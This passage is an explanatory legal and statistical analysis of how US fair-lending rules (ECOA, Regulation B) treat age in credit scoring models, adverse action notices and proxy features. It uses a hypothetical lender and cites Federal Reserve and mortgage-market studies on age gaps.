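A rejected applicant does not see the scoring system's calculations. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the lender to give her a written notice that names the lender and the agency that regulates it, and describes the ban on credit discrimination. The notice must either give the specific reasons for the decision or tell her that she may ask for them. She has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. A lender that received 150 or fewer applications in the previous year may give the notice and the reasons orally.

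The duty applies when a lender takes adverse action, such as refusing a loan, closing an account or refusing to raise a credit limit. It does not apply if the lender makes a counteroffer and the applicant accepts it. If Larkfield offered the 24-year-old $5,000 instead of the $10,000 she asked for, and she accepted, she might never learn that her age had counted against her.

The reasons a lender gives must be the principal ones. It may not just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. But it need not explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is specific enough. The CFPB does not require a particular number of reasons and thinks more than four are unlikely to help. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to go further and show applicants all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, according to *What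 Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two ways to find the principal reasons behind a score. Both compare the applicant's points on each feature with an average, taken either among applicants who scored at or just above the cutoff or among all applicants. The lender may also use another method that gives substantially similar results.

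Suppose the 24-year-old applies when Larkfield is using the scorecard with points for age. She scores 175:

| Feature | Her points | Average just above the cutoff | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 35 | 56 | 21 | 45 | 10 |
| Annual income | 55 | 52 | none | 54 | none |
| Share of credit limit used | 75 | 69 | none | 55 | none |
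| Age | 10 | 25 | 15 | 22 | 12 |

Credit history is her largest shortfall by one method, and age is her largest by the other. A lender that gave only one reason could therefore change that reason by switching methods. Larkfield should disclose both factors because both matter so much here. The CFPB requires a lender to disclose every factor that was a principal reason, and it makes no exception for age.

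Larkfield could write just "age" without adding that she was too young. This may confuse her, because the same notice must tell her that federal law forbids lenders to discriminate by age. The CFPB lets lenders add a line explaining that the Act permits certain scoring systems to consider age.

A lender that uses a points table should not normally give age as a reason in a notice to an applicant aged 62 or over. These applicants get at least as many points for age as any younger group, so their points for age will rarely fall below the average. If a notice does list age, the applicant has good reason to suspect a violation.

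When a loan officer also reviews applications, the reasons given for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the 24-year-old passes the scorecard and the officer then refuses her because of her cash flow, the notice must list cash flow as the reason. If her score falls in a gray area and the officer refuses her after a review, the reasons must come from both stages. If the lender refuses an applicant automatically, it must state the factor that triggered the refusal, such as the applicant being a minor.

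Many applicants get a second set of reasons under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. A lender that relied on a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. The CFPB does not accept this list as a substitute for the reasons that ECOA requires. Larkfield may have refused the applicant over something that is not in her credit report, such as her age.

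A model with interactions has no table of points to compare, so lenders often estimate each feature's contribution after the model has scored an applicant. One widely used method calculates Shapley values. It starts from a reference applicant, changes her features one at a time to those of the real applicant, and averages each change's effect on the score over every possible order.

The method can hide the effect of age. The 67-year-old who uses 70% of her credit limit scores 196, while a 58-year-old who uses 20% scores 214. If the lender starts with the younger applicant and changes age from 58 to 67 before changing credit use, the age change raises the score by 8 points, from 214 to 222. If it changes age after credit use, the age change lowers the score by 8 points, from 204 to 196. These two effects average to zero, so the method attributes the whole 18-point difference to credit use.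 A notice based on this result would not mention age, although Larkfield would have approved the same woman at 58.

### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), such explanations only approximate the model, and a lender must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible with some models. The CFPB concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is not a defense.

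In September 2023, the CFPB issued a second circular, later printed in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), about lenders that tick boxes on the sample notices attached to Regulation B. A lender whose model rejected an applicant because of her profession would probably break the law by ticking "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", even if the lender believed that her profession affected her future income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would likewise need to say more than "purchasing history", and might have to name the type of shop or the goods.

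The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn during a review that had begun the month before, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), says that the agency did not dispute the documents' legal analysis. The center has also advised consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court, and NCLC (2025) lists them by statute.

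The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and § 1002.9, not from the circulars, and the 2023 circular stated that such documents impose no legal requirements. The 2026 rule did not revise the duty either, since the CFPB lists the rule's subjects as disparate impact, discouragement and special purpose credit programs. A lender that cannot work out why its model rejected an applicant still cannot give that applicant the specific reasons the regulation requires.

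Lenders now have some more freedom in how detailed their reasons must be. The example about shopping asked for more detail than the official comments clearly require, so a lender might now argue that "purchasing history" is enough. The example about professions has firmer support, because the comments still require reasons that accurately describe the factors in the score. They also prohibit Larkfield from telling the 24-year-old that she lost points for "length of employment" when she lost them for her age.

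## Features that stand in for age: disparate treatment and proxies

A lender that leaves age out of its model does not have to meet the conditions for scoring age, but the model may still sort applicants partly by age because other features contain information about it. Lawyers and computer scientists call such a feature a proxy for age, but they mean different things by the word, and most of those meanings have no legal consequence under the current Regulation B.

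### Three meanings of "proxy"

Some definitions of a proxy depend on intention, others on cause and effect, and others on statistical association, as Tschantz found in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), a survey of earlier work. For age in lending, the main possibilities are:

- a deliberate proxy, which the lender chose in order to sort applicants by age
- a statistical proxy, which predicts default only because it tracks age
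- a correlate, which rises or falls with age but predicts default for reasons of its own

Suppose a manager at Larkfield wants fewer retired customers but knows she may not lower their scores because of their age. She deducts points from everyone who applies on paper, because most of those applicants are retired. She is deliberately using paper applications as a proxy for age. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) describes redlining as working the same way. After laws banned racial discrimination in lending and insurance, many companies refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods instead.

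First names can be a statistical proxy for age. Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* describes a hypothetical model that learns that people named James and Mary repay less often than people named Michael and Jessica. James and Mary were the most common baby names in the 1950s, and Michael and Jessica were the most common in the 1990s. Names don't cause missed payments, so they should not predict repayment among borrowers of the same age.

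Income is correlated with age because it tends to fall at retirement. But it would also help predict default among 45-year-olds, because a borrower with more money can cover her payments more easily. Upstart considers correlation alone too broad a definition of a proxy, since even credit scores are correlated with demographic traits. The company has an interest in a narrow definition, but its point is sound, because a lender that gave up every feature correlated with age would have almost none left for scoring applicants.

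A deliberate proxy doesn't have to predict default. Even if Larkfield's manager is wrong about how retired people repay loans, she would still have chosen the feature in order to exclude them.

### What Regulation B now prohibits

The 2026 rule replaced comment 6(a)-2, the official comment on neutral criteria. In the new version, the CFPB states that the Act prohibits such criteria only if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected trait.

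The comment covers only deliberate proxies. If a model learned to use first names on its own, the names would function as a proxy for age, but nobody would have intended them to. Larkfield's income bands fit the comment's wording even less. The word "applied" does extend the comment to some features that a lender chose innocently. For example, Larkfield might have had a good reason to discourage paper applications, such as the cost of processing them. If it then waived the deduction for everyone except retired applicants, it would be applying the policy to put them at a disadvantage.

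The comment treats all prohibited bases alike, although lenders may openly use age in ways that they may not use race. Any lender may favor applicants aged 62 or over, so a deliberate proxy that helped only them would do what the lender could already do directly. A sound scoring system may also deduct points from a 22-year-old because of her age. It is less clear whether it may use a deliberate proxy for youth, because the exception in Regulation B covers "an applicant's age" and does not mention substitutes. If the system failed the tests of soundness, the lender could use such a proxy to evade them. Even in a sound system, a deliberate proxy that lowered a 67-year-old's score would evade the rule against assigning a negative value to her age.

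Applicants rarely have direct evidence of disparate treatment, such as a memo in which the lender admits it. According to Kumar and colleagues, most federal appeals courts have adapted a procedure from employment cases. The applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the lender gives a legitimate reason for its decision, and the applicant then tries to show that the reason is a pretext. During the rulemaking, an industry commenter asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment. The agency declined and left courts to decide what evidence is enough.

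### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Two Supreme Court cases help show what a court might require. Neither concerns lending, but judges often draw on other areas of discrimination law when interpreting ECOA.

In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old employee shortly before he completed the ten years of service he needed to secure his pension, and he sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not in itself age discrimination, although it breaks federal pension law. Age and years of service are correlated, but a 35-year-old may have worked at a company longer than a 62-year-old. But the Court also said, in a passage Prince and Schwarcz quote, that an employer could be using pension status as a proxy for age if it targeted people near their pensions on the assumption that they were older.

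Length of credit history, like years of service in *Hazen Paper*, tends to increase with age but is distinct from it. Larkfield's 24-year-old applicant lost points because her credit history was only two years long, as an applicant of any age would have. Under the reasoning in *Hazen Paper*, this is not age discrimination unless Larkfield chose the feature because it expected people with short histories to be young.

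In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans absolute preference for many state jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney had done well in the civil service examinations but lost out to veterans with lower scores. To prove intentional discrimination under the Constitution, she had to show that the legislature had chosen or reaffirmed the policy at least partly "because of" its effect on women, and not merely "in spite of" it. Showing that legislators knew what the effect would be was not enough to prove intent.

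The best argument for this standard is that lenders almost always know some of the effects of their criteria, such as that requiring a long credit history excludes many young people. If knowing about these effects counted as intending them, Larkfield could be liable for using nearly any feature that predicts repayment.

The standard does not require hostility, however. Larkfield's manager may like retired people but believe that they default more often. If she penalizes paper applications to reduce the number of older borrowers, she is choosing the feature because of its effect on them, even though her ultimate aim is profit.

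### How a model uses age without seeing it

A model needs no one's intention to use age. Suppose that the following formula describes default among Larkfield's past borrowers:

risk = a + bH + cA

Here risk is the chance of default in percentage points, H is the borrower's years of credit history, and A is 1 if the borrower is 62 or over and 0 otherwise. Let a = 15, b = −0.2 and c = −3. Each additional year of history lowers the risk by 0.2 points. At any given length of history, the risk is 3 points lower for borrowers aged 62 and over than for younger ones.

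Now Larkfield removes A and fits the model again. People with long histories are more likely to be old, and the best straight-line estimate of A from H is:

A = e + dH + u

The term u is whatever part of A the line fails to predict, and it is uncorrelated with H. Substituting this into the formula for risk gives:

risk = (a + ce) + (b + cd)H + cu

Because u is not an input to the model, cu becomes part of its error. The weight on credit history changes from b to b + cd. Suppose d = 0.02, meaning each extra year of history raises the share of borrowers aged 62 or over by 2 percentage points. The new weight is −0.2 + (−3 × 0.02) = −0.26. The extra −0.06 comes from age and makes up 23% of the new weight. Larkfield's software moves part of the effect of age onto credit history because this makes its predictions more accurate.

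If borrowers aged 62 and over were instead 3 points riskier than others, the weight on credit history would shrink to −0.14. If they were 10 points riskier, the two effects would cancel and the weight would be zero. Larkfield might then drop credit history as useless, although it would predict default well among people of the same age. A small weight is therefore poor evidence that a feature carries no information about age.

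This calculation also distinguishes two definitions of a proxy that sound alike. In a 2007 study that Kumar and colleagues discuss, the Federal Reserve Board was concerned with features that predict repayment "solely" as proxies for demographic traits, which means b = 0, as with first names. Prince and Schwarcz require only that a feature's usefulness derive "at least in part" from its link with the protected trait. Larkfield's credit history feature is therefore a proxy under their definition but not under the Board's.

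Under the wider definition, almost every feature is a proxy to some degree, because cd is not zero whenever age affects risk and the feature is correlated with age. A regulator using that definition would have to say what degree is unacceptable. The percentage is also hard to calculate for complex models. In a linear model, the weight shows how much a feature matters, but Kumar and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed measure for models with many interactions.

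### Testing whether a feature reveals age

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that does not depend on whether borrowers default. Sharma, who works at Upstart, asks whether any value of a feature reveals that a person belongs to a protected group. Average correlations can miss this. In one of Sharma's simulations, a narrow range of a feature was strongly associated with group membership, yet the ordinary correlation between the feature and membership was close to zero.

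The test flags a feature if, within some range of its values, the group's share reaches a threshold:

threshold = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B sets how strongly a value must point to the group. If a fifth of Larkfield's applicants are 62 or over and B is 19, as in Sharma's illustration, the threshold is 83%. A credit history of 45 years or more would exceed it, since few people open an account before 17.

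Sharma suggests that a lender could limit such a feature's effect instead of removing it. Larkfield's original scorecard already does this by giving 80 points for any credit history over ten years, so a 67-year-old with forty years of credit gets the same 80 points as a 45-year-old with twenty.

Low values of the feature are more of a problem. Suppose people under 25 make up 15% of applicants but 70% of those with less than three years of history. That corresponds to a B of about 13. The feature would pass with B set at 19 and fail with B set at 3, which Sharma uses in another example. Sharma leaves the choice of B to the lender and suggests using features that people already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. The test can give a lender a consistent way to screen hundreds of features, but it cannot determine which of them are unlawful. It may also flag a feature that the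 lender has an excellent reason to include in the model.

### Proxies that nobody chose

Removing a flagged feature may achieve little. If Larkfield dropped credit history, a machine learning model could give more weight to years at the same address or to a paid-off mortgage. Each is a weaker sign of age than a 45-year credit history, but together they may indicate age quite well. To catch such combinations, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, search for any component of a model that is closely correlated with a protected trait and influences the model's output.

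Prince and Schwarcz argue that machine learning makes unintended proxies almost inevitable when a forbidden trait predicts the outcome for reasons the permitted data do not capture. They imagine a life insurer whose model raises prices for members of a Facebook group about genetic testing for a cancer risk. The insurer trained the model only to predict claims and may not know that membership affects the price, let alone why. If the insurer removes the obvious proxies, the model will use less obvious ones.

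Gillis (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about credit in *The Input Fallacy*, calling it a "false hope" that excluding inputs will make an algorithm nondiscriminatory. Kumar and colleagues describe her work on mortgage data, in which the variables together predicted race better than zip code did. Gillis would have regulators test the results of a lender's model instead of its inputs. Such tests are central to disparate-impact claims, which the CFPB no longer recognizes under ECOA.

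These arguments expose a weakness in a rule based on intent. A manager who wanted to avoid older borrowers would have to think of a proxy and might leave evidence of it, but a lender using machine learning can get much the same result without anyone thinking about age. Commenters raised this after the CFPB proposed its rule in November 2025. The CFPB answered that lenders still may not use a neutral policy as a proxy or pretext for discrimination, and that if the law leaves unintended effects uncovered, that was Congress's choice. It also worried that liability for those effects would burden AI developers and make it harder for lenders to use their models to expand credit.

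The seriousness of the problem depends on why age predicts default. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish traits that stand in for something a company could measure from traits whose predictive power it can't capture any other way. Suppose older borrowers are safer mainly because they have more savings. If Larkfield added savings to its model, c might shrink from −3 to −1. With the other numbers unchanged, age would then account for 0.02 of a weight of 0.22, or 9%. But if no available data explained the difference, adding features would mostly give the model more ways to reconstruct age.

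Prince and Schwarcz object to unintended proxies because laws against using predictive traits aim to prevent certain outcomes, whatever the company's motive. Under ECOA, that argument is stronger for applicants aged 62 and over than for young borrowers. Congress let sound scoring systems count a young borrower's age against them, but barred those systems from assigning a negative value to the age of applicants 62 and over, even where the data would support one. A model can impose a similar penalty on these older applicants through retirement-related features.

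### Scoring everyone at the same age

In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) propose a way to remove proxy effects without discarding useful features. Their method requires the lender to put the forbidden trait into the model.

Larkfield would fit its model with age included, which gives credit history its own weight of −0.2. When it scored new applicants, it would ignore their actual ages and give everyone the same value of A. The usual choice is the average, which keeps the overall predicted default rate correct. If a fifth of borrowers are 62 or over, A is 0.2 for everyone, and the formula becomes:

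risk = 15 − 0.2H − (3 × 0.2) = 14.4 − 0.2H

The table compares this with a model that uses each applicant's real age and one that omits age. It uses an assumed average credit history of ten years and sets e to zero, so the model without age is risk = 15 − 0.26H.

| Applicant | Real age used | Age omitted | Same age for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 24, 2 years of history | 14.6% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
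| Age 45, 20 years of history | 11.0% | 9.8% | 10.4% |
| Age 67, 2 years of history | 11.6% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Age 67, 40 years of history | 4.0% | 4.6% | 6.4% |

When Larkfield omits age, the 45-year-old benefits because her long history resembles an older borrower's. The 67-year-old widow loses the most because her two-year history resembles a young borrower's. The remedy removes the part of each estimate that comes from inferring the borrower's age. The 24-year-old still has a higher estimated risk than the 45-year-old, because a short history predicts risk independently of age.

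The change would leave some older applicants worse off. The 67-year-old with forty years of history goes from 4.6% to 6.4%, because the proxy had helped her in this example. If older borrowers were riskier than younger ones, the change could help her instead.

The calculation would also need more than two age groups. If it only split applicants at 62, credit history could still stand in for the difference between a 24-year-old and a 45-year-old, which was large in Montgomery Ward's figures from the 1970s.

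The choice of the common age matters more in models with interactions. In the earlier example, an applicant who used 70% of her credit limit scored 204 at age 58 and 196 at age 67. With a cutoff of 200, Larkfield would approve her if it scored everyone as 58 and refuse her if it scored everyone as 67. It could instead calculate her score at several ages and take a weighted average, which *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) calls marginalizing. Weighting her scores at 30, 45, 58 and 67 equally would give her 197.

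Prince and Schwarcz doubt that the law clearly permits this remedy, because the company has to use a protected trait to neutralize it. They also worry that a company might discover how predictive the trait is and be tempted to discriminate. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) defends a similar approach in hiring, in which the system uses race during training but not when it evaluates applicants.

Age is an easier case than race because lenders normally know their customers' dates of birth, and Regulation B expressly allows a sound scoring system to use age as a predictive variable. But if Larkfield's system counts as one that scores age, the rule for applicants aged 62 and over requires it to lower their estimated risk for age by at least as much as the data support. The data support a reduction of 3 percentage points, and the remedy gives them only 0.6. Larkfield could argue that its system does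 not score age, since every applicant gets the same value, but Regulation B does not settle whether that is correct. Larkfield could satisfy the rule's wording by scoring everyone as if they were 62, but this would make younger applicants look less risky than they are, and Larkfield would probably tighten its cutoff to compensate.

### Retirement income

Regulation B prohibits some uses of income source as a feature, whether or not the lender intends to sort applicants by age. Under § 1002.6(b)(5), a lender may not discount or exclude income because it comes from a pension, an annuity or another retirement benefit. The same rule covers income from part-time work, which many older people also rely on.

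Suppose a 67-year-old has a long credit history, uses 45% of her limit and has a pension of $36,000. On Larkfield's original scorecard she scores 80 + 65 + 55 = 200 and gets her loan. Larkfield then switches to a model that has separate inputs for wages and pensions, and training leads it to count each dollar of pension as 90 cents of wages. Her income now counts as $32,400, which puts her in the lowest income band and lowers her score by 15 points. Larkfield refuses her and violates the rule, even if nobody at the company knew that the model discounted pensions.

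Accurate data would not be a defense, because the CFPB requires lenders to assess each applicant's retirement income individually. A lender may consider how much an applicant receives and how long the income will probably continue. If she wants a ten-year loan and her annuity ends in five years, the lender may take that into account.

To comply, a lender may ignore income entirely, add up everything the applicant reports without checking it, or check each source and leave out whatever proves unreliable. Suppose an applicant reports a $24,000 pension and $12,000 from occasional consulting. If the lender checks only the consulting income and finds that it has ended, it may drop the $12,000 but must treat the unchecked pension as reliable. It may not score the number of retirement benefits an applicant receives, although it may consider that an applicant has two jobs.

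The rule bars lenders from marking down an applicant's income because of its source, but they may still score the amount, so a $32,000 pension may earn as few points as a $32,000 salary.

### Hard cases

The year in which an applicant finished high school reveals age almost as well as a date of birth. Someone who graduated in 1977 is probably about 67. The year is likely to be a statistical proxy, since it is hard to think of a reason other than age why it would predict default, and a court might infer that a lender who chose it wanted to know applicants' ages. A lender with a judgmental system has a further problem, because Regulation B forbids it to base decisions on information "related exclusively to age". The year of a college degree is more ambiguous. A 45-year-old who graduated last year may be starting a new career, so the date gives information about her prospects that her age does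 not.

Retired status is less closely tied to age, since some police officers retire at 50 and some people work past 75. It can also matter to repayment, because a retired person is less likely to get a raise. *Hazen Paper* would therefore help a lender that used retired status, but the lender would still have to comply with the rule on retirement income. If Larkfield counted an applicant's pension in full but deducted 15 points because she was retired, her score would be the same as if it had discounted the pension. A court could reasonably treat the deduction as a way around the rule.

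In Larkfield's example, length of credit history is mostly a correlate of age rather than a proxy for it, and the lender has an obvious reason to reward a long record of repayment. It could become a proxy if Larkfield deducted points from anyone with more than 45 years of history. The deduction would fall almost entirely on people aged 62 or over, and Larkfield would struggle to explain why a long record of repayment should suggest a higher risk of default.

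A model might unexpectedly pick out a feature such as an applicant's email provider. Older people may have kept addresses from providers popular in the 1990s. The provider might also reveal something about income or how often a person changes services. Larkfield can investigate by adding age to the model. If applicants with an old provider lose 12 points without age in the model and 11 with it, the provider is mainly a correlate. If the loss drops to 1 point, the provider is almost entirely a statistical proxy. Neither result would mean that it was a deliberate proxy when the model first selected it.

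Suppose the loss does drop to 1 point, and Larkfield keeps the feature anyway because it makes the model more accurate. Under *Feeney*, knowing about the effect on older applicants is not enough, and Larkfield could say that it kept the feature in spite of that effect. But Massachusetts could reward veterans without wanting to exclude women. Larkfield's wish for accuracy is difficult to separate from a wish to sort by age, because it now knows that its email feature improves accuracy almost entirely by identifying older people. An applicant would have a good argument that Larkfield reaffirmed the feature because of what it revealed about age. The argument would be much weaker for credit history, which keeps 77% of its weight after the model accounts for age.

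No court appears to have decided such a case under the new comment. Until one does, Larkfield would be safer dropping the email feature or scoring all applicants as if they were the same age. It would also have had less to explain if it had never run the test, so a rule based on intent gives lenders a reason not to test what their models have learned.

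## What studies have found about age in credit models and lending decisions

Larkfield could test its own email feature, but outsiders can rarely test a commercial credit score because the companies that build scores keep their formulas secret. To study the role of age, the Federal Reserve built its own score. Congress had ordered the research in 2003, and the Federal Reserve Board published the results in *Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit* (2007). Avery, Brevoort and Canner extended the analysis in a journal article, *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (2012).

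### A credit score rebuilt to be neutral on age

The data are more than twenty years old. The Board took a random sample of records from TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, as they stood in June 2003 and December 2004. The Social Security Administration supplied dates of birth, sex and race for most of the people in the sample. The main analysis covers the 232,467 people who had credit scores.

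The Board then built a points system much like Larkfield's, choosing from 312 features of each credit record. It counted a borrower as bad if she fell 90 days behind on an account within 18 months. It used three scorecards: one for people with no more than two accounts, one for people with serious blemishes such as a past 90-day delinquency, and a "clean" one for everyone else. The final score was a percentile, so half the sample scored 50 or less.

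Average scores rose steeply with age, as figures from Avery and colleagues show:

| Age | Average score | Share in the lowest quarter of scores | Share in the highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 32.5 | 41% | 1% |
| 30 to 39 | 40.3 | 37% | 13% |
| 40 to 49 | 47.9 | 28% | 23% |
| 50 to 61 | 55.5 | 20% | 32% |
| 62 and over | 67.7 | 9% | 51% |

The 35-point credit score gap between the youngest and oldest groups was larger than the 29-point gap between white and Black people. Short credit histories explain only part of the age gap. The Federal Reserve Board traced about 22 of the 35 points to differences between people on the same scorecard. Half of those 22 points came from payment history, because younger people had missed more payments.

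Length of credit history still mattered a good deal. On the clean scorecard, the predicted odds of repaying were about 5.4 times as high for a person whose accounts were almost 19 years old on average as for someone whose accounts averaged less than ten months, if their records were otherwise the same. Nearly half of that advantage, measured in points, came from reaching an average of 16 months. The feature therefore separated newcomers to credit from everyone else much more than it separated 45-year-olds from 67-year-olds.

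When the Board removed the feature from the clean scorecard, the scores of people under 30 rose by 5.4 points, and their gap with people aged 62 and over shrank by about a quarter. But 46% of people had scores that moved at least a point in the wrong direction (a good borrower's score fell, for example), while 30% had scores that moved in the right direction. The Board considered this a significant loss of accuracy.

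Another of its measures, the KS statistic, makes the loss look small. The statistic is the largest difference, at any score, between the shares of bad and good borrowers who fall below that score. It fell only from 73.0 to 72.8 when the Board dropped a feature related to credit history length from each of the three scorecards.

Removing a feature does not reveal whether it had been standing in for age. To find that out, the Board kept all the features and recalculated their weights with age in the model:

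log(odds of repayment) = constant + weights for credit features + adjustment for age

The adjustment could differ for each year of age, with wider age bands for the very old. The Board estimated the formula once on everyone and once on people aged 40 or over. It then left out the adjustment when it calculated scores, so that each credit feature counted only for what it predicted among people of the same age. Scoring all of Larkfield's applicants at a common age works the same way.

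When the Board used the whole sample, people under 30 scored an average of 0.4 points lower under an age-neutral score than under the ordinary score, which ignored age. People aged 62 and over scored an average of 1.5 points higher. The ordinary score had slightly favored the young at the expense of the old, and an age-neutral score would have widened the gap between the two groups. However, 19- and 20-year-olds did no better under the ordinary score than under the neutral one.

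A similar exercise for race changed the average score of Black people by only 0.1 points, and the Board found little evidence of such an effect by sex. Few credit features were closely correlated with race or sex. Avery and colleagues found that features measuring length of credit history had correlations with age as high as 0.4, higher than any feature's correlation with repayment.

Avery and colleagues found that the ordinary, age-blind model understated the value of a long credit history. This is surprising because older people have longer histories and repay more often, so one might expect the model to exaggerate that value. On the clean scorecard, having the typical account age of people aged 62 and over, rather than that of people aged 30 or under, multiplied the predicted odds of repayment by about 2.1 in the ordinary model and about 2.6 in the age-neutral models.

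Older people had far better scores than the young, but they did slightly worse than other people with equally good records. This matches the version of Larkfield's formula in which older borrowers are riskier than their other features suggest, so the weight on credit history shrinks when the lender leaves out age.

Avery and colleagues also reran their feature selection in an age-neutral setting. They saw the same pattern and found little sign that the ordinary model had wrongly left out features because of their link with age.

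The effect was small. If a lender's cutoff had been somewhere between 25 and 50, and everyone aged 62 and over had gained exactly 1.5 points, fewer than 1% of them would have gone from refusal to approval. Avery and colleagues recommended doing nothing. They thought an age-neutral model would be the best remedy in principle, but that score builders lacked the data to make one. That objection is weaker for a lender that builds its own model, since it normally knows its borrowers' ages.

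Avery and colleagues use "disparate impact" differently from lawyers, to mean that a feature gets some of its predictive power by standing in for a protected trait. Their finding of little or no disparate impact by race is therefore compatible with a gap of 29 points between white and Black people, and their finding of a small effect by age is compatible with a gap of 35 points.

The research also provides little evidence about models that use income, spending or machine learning, because the Board's score was a simple points system based on credit records. Its scores did resemble two commercial scores of the time, with group averages mostly within two points. About 17% of the people in the original sample had no TransUnion score, usually because they had too few active accounts. Young adults are more likely to have few accounts, so a study of scores probably misses some of the people most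 harmed by a short credit history.

Credit scores were too low for recent immigrants aged 30 or over, who had short credit histories like those of young people but repaid like others their own age. Removing the average age of accounts from the clean scorecard raised their scores by 6.7 points, more than it raised the scores of people under 30.

### Who gets a mortgage

A credit score is only one part of a lending decision. Mortgage data show what lenders decided, and the confidential version of the federal data has included each applicant's age in years since 2018. In *The Age Gap in Mortgage Access* (2023), Amornsiripanitch, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used the confidential data to study about 5 million applications to refinance a home loan between 2018 and 2020. The study includes only applications with a single applicant, because it is unclear whose age matters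 when a couple applies. Limiting the study to refinancing also avoids mixing homeowners with renters, who tend to be much poorer.

Amornsiripanitch compared applications from the same month and neighborhood, and adjusted for credit score, income, debts, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and other features. Lenders rejected 17.5% of applications. Compared with applicants aged 18 to 24, the chance of rejection was 2.4 percentage points higher for people in their fifties, 3.5 points higher for people in their sixties, and 5.5 points higher for people aged 70 and over. Black applicants were 2.6 points more likely than white applicants to be rejected, and Hispanic applicants were 1.6 points more likely. The age gap was smaller, but did not disappear, among people who had applied to the same lender.

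*Management Science* accepted a newer version of the paper in 2026. The online appendix to Amornsiripanitch's *The Age Gap in Mortgage Access* covers 7.5 million applications, including some for home purchases. These were stronger applicants, with an average credit score of 754 and a rejection rate of under 6%. The appendix also separates the lender's decision from that of automated underwriting software, which recommends whether to accept a loan. The table gives the results for refinancing, in percentage points relative to applicants aged 18 to 29:

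| Age | Extra rejections by lenders, unadjusted | Extra rejections by lenders, adjusted | Extra rejections by software, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 39 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 40 to 49 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 50 to 59 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 60 to 69 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 70 and over | 5.4 | 3.9 | −0.1 |

The software rejected applicants aged 70 and over about as often as similar people under 30. Allowing for statistical error, any gap was probably no more than about half a percentage point. Lenders rejected the older group almost 4 percentage points more often, even after adjusting for what the software had recommended. Most of the gap must therefore arise outside the software, for example when an appraiser values the house or an employee checks the documents.

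Amornsiripanitch also compared financial technology lenders with other lenders, for purchases and refinancing together. The gap between the oldest and youngest applicants was 5.3 points at the technology lenders and 1.6 points elsewhere, which is a reason not to assume that automation protects older applicants. The comparison does not show why the gap was larger at the technology lenders. They might use stricter models of their own, or they might attract older applicants who differ from other lenders' customers in ways the data do not record.

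### Explanations for the mortgage gap

The oldest applicants look like good risks judging by their credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. In the newer data, those aged 70 and over had an average credit score of 773, the highest of any age group, and were borrowing only 63% of their home's value on average. Their incomes were lower than those of middle-aged applicants, but the study adjusts for income.

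Lenders must record a reason for each refusal, and in the 2023 study Amornsiripanitch found that "insufficient collateral" accounted for 50% to 70% of the gap in rejection rates for applicants aged 50 and over. This reason usually means that the home was worth too little for the loan requested. Older owners may be less able to maintain their homes. In separate research, Amornsiripanitch, Philip Strahan and Song Zhang found that homes sold by older people had undergone fewer major renovations and were more often in poor repair.

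Some of the gap may also come from who applies. Many people try to pay off their mortgage before they retire, so a 72-year-old who wants to refinance may be in financial trouble that her credit score does not yet show. A 23-year-old who already has a home to refinance is also unusual, and probably has better finances than most people that age. Both effects would make the measured gap larger than the true effect of age.

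Lenders may also consider the borrower's risk of death. A death can lead to early repayment or foreclosure, either of which may cost the lender money. The pattern of rejections fits this explanation fairly well. In the 2023 study, each additional year of age raised the chance of rejection by about 0.1 percentage points before age 70 and 0.33 percentage points after. The rise was slower for women, who live longer. The published version of *The Age Gap in Mortgage Access* also examines the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death rose sharply for older people, and concludes that mortality risk explains part of the gap in rejections.

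Mortality risk, rather than prejudice, could be the explanation, but a lender would struggle to justify relying on it legally unless the loan was poorly secured. The average applicant aged 70 or over in the newer data had 37% equity, enough for the loan to be well secured. Refused applicants may have had much less equity.

The evidence on prejudice is mixed. Amornsiripanitch found that the gap for applicants aged 70 and over was slightly smaller in counties where a few lenders dominate, whereas prejudice might be expected to widen the gap where lenders face little competition. The gap for that group also had no clear link with a measure of each state's bias against older people, although the gap for people in their fifties was larger in the more biased states.

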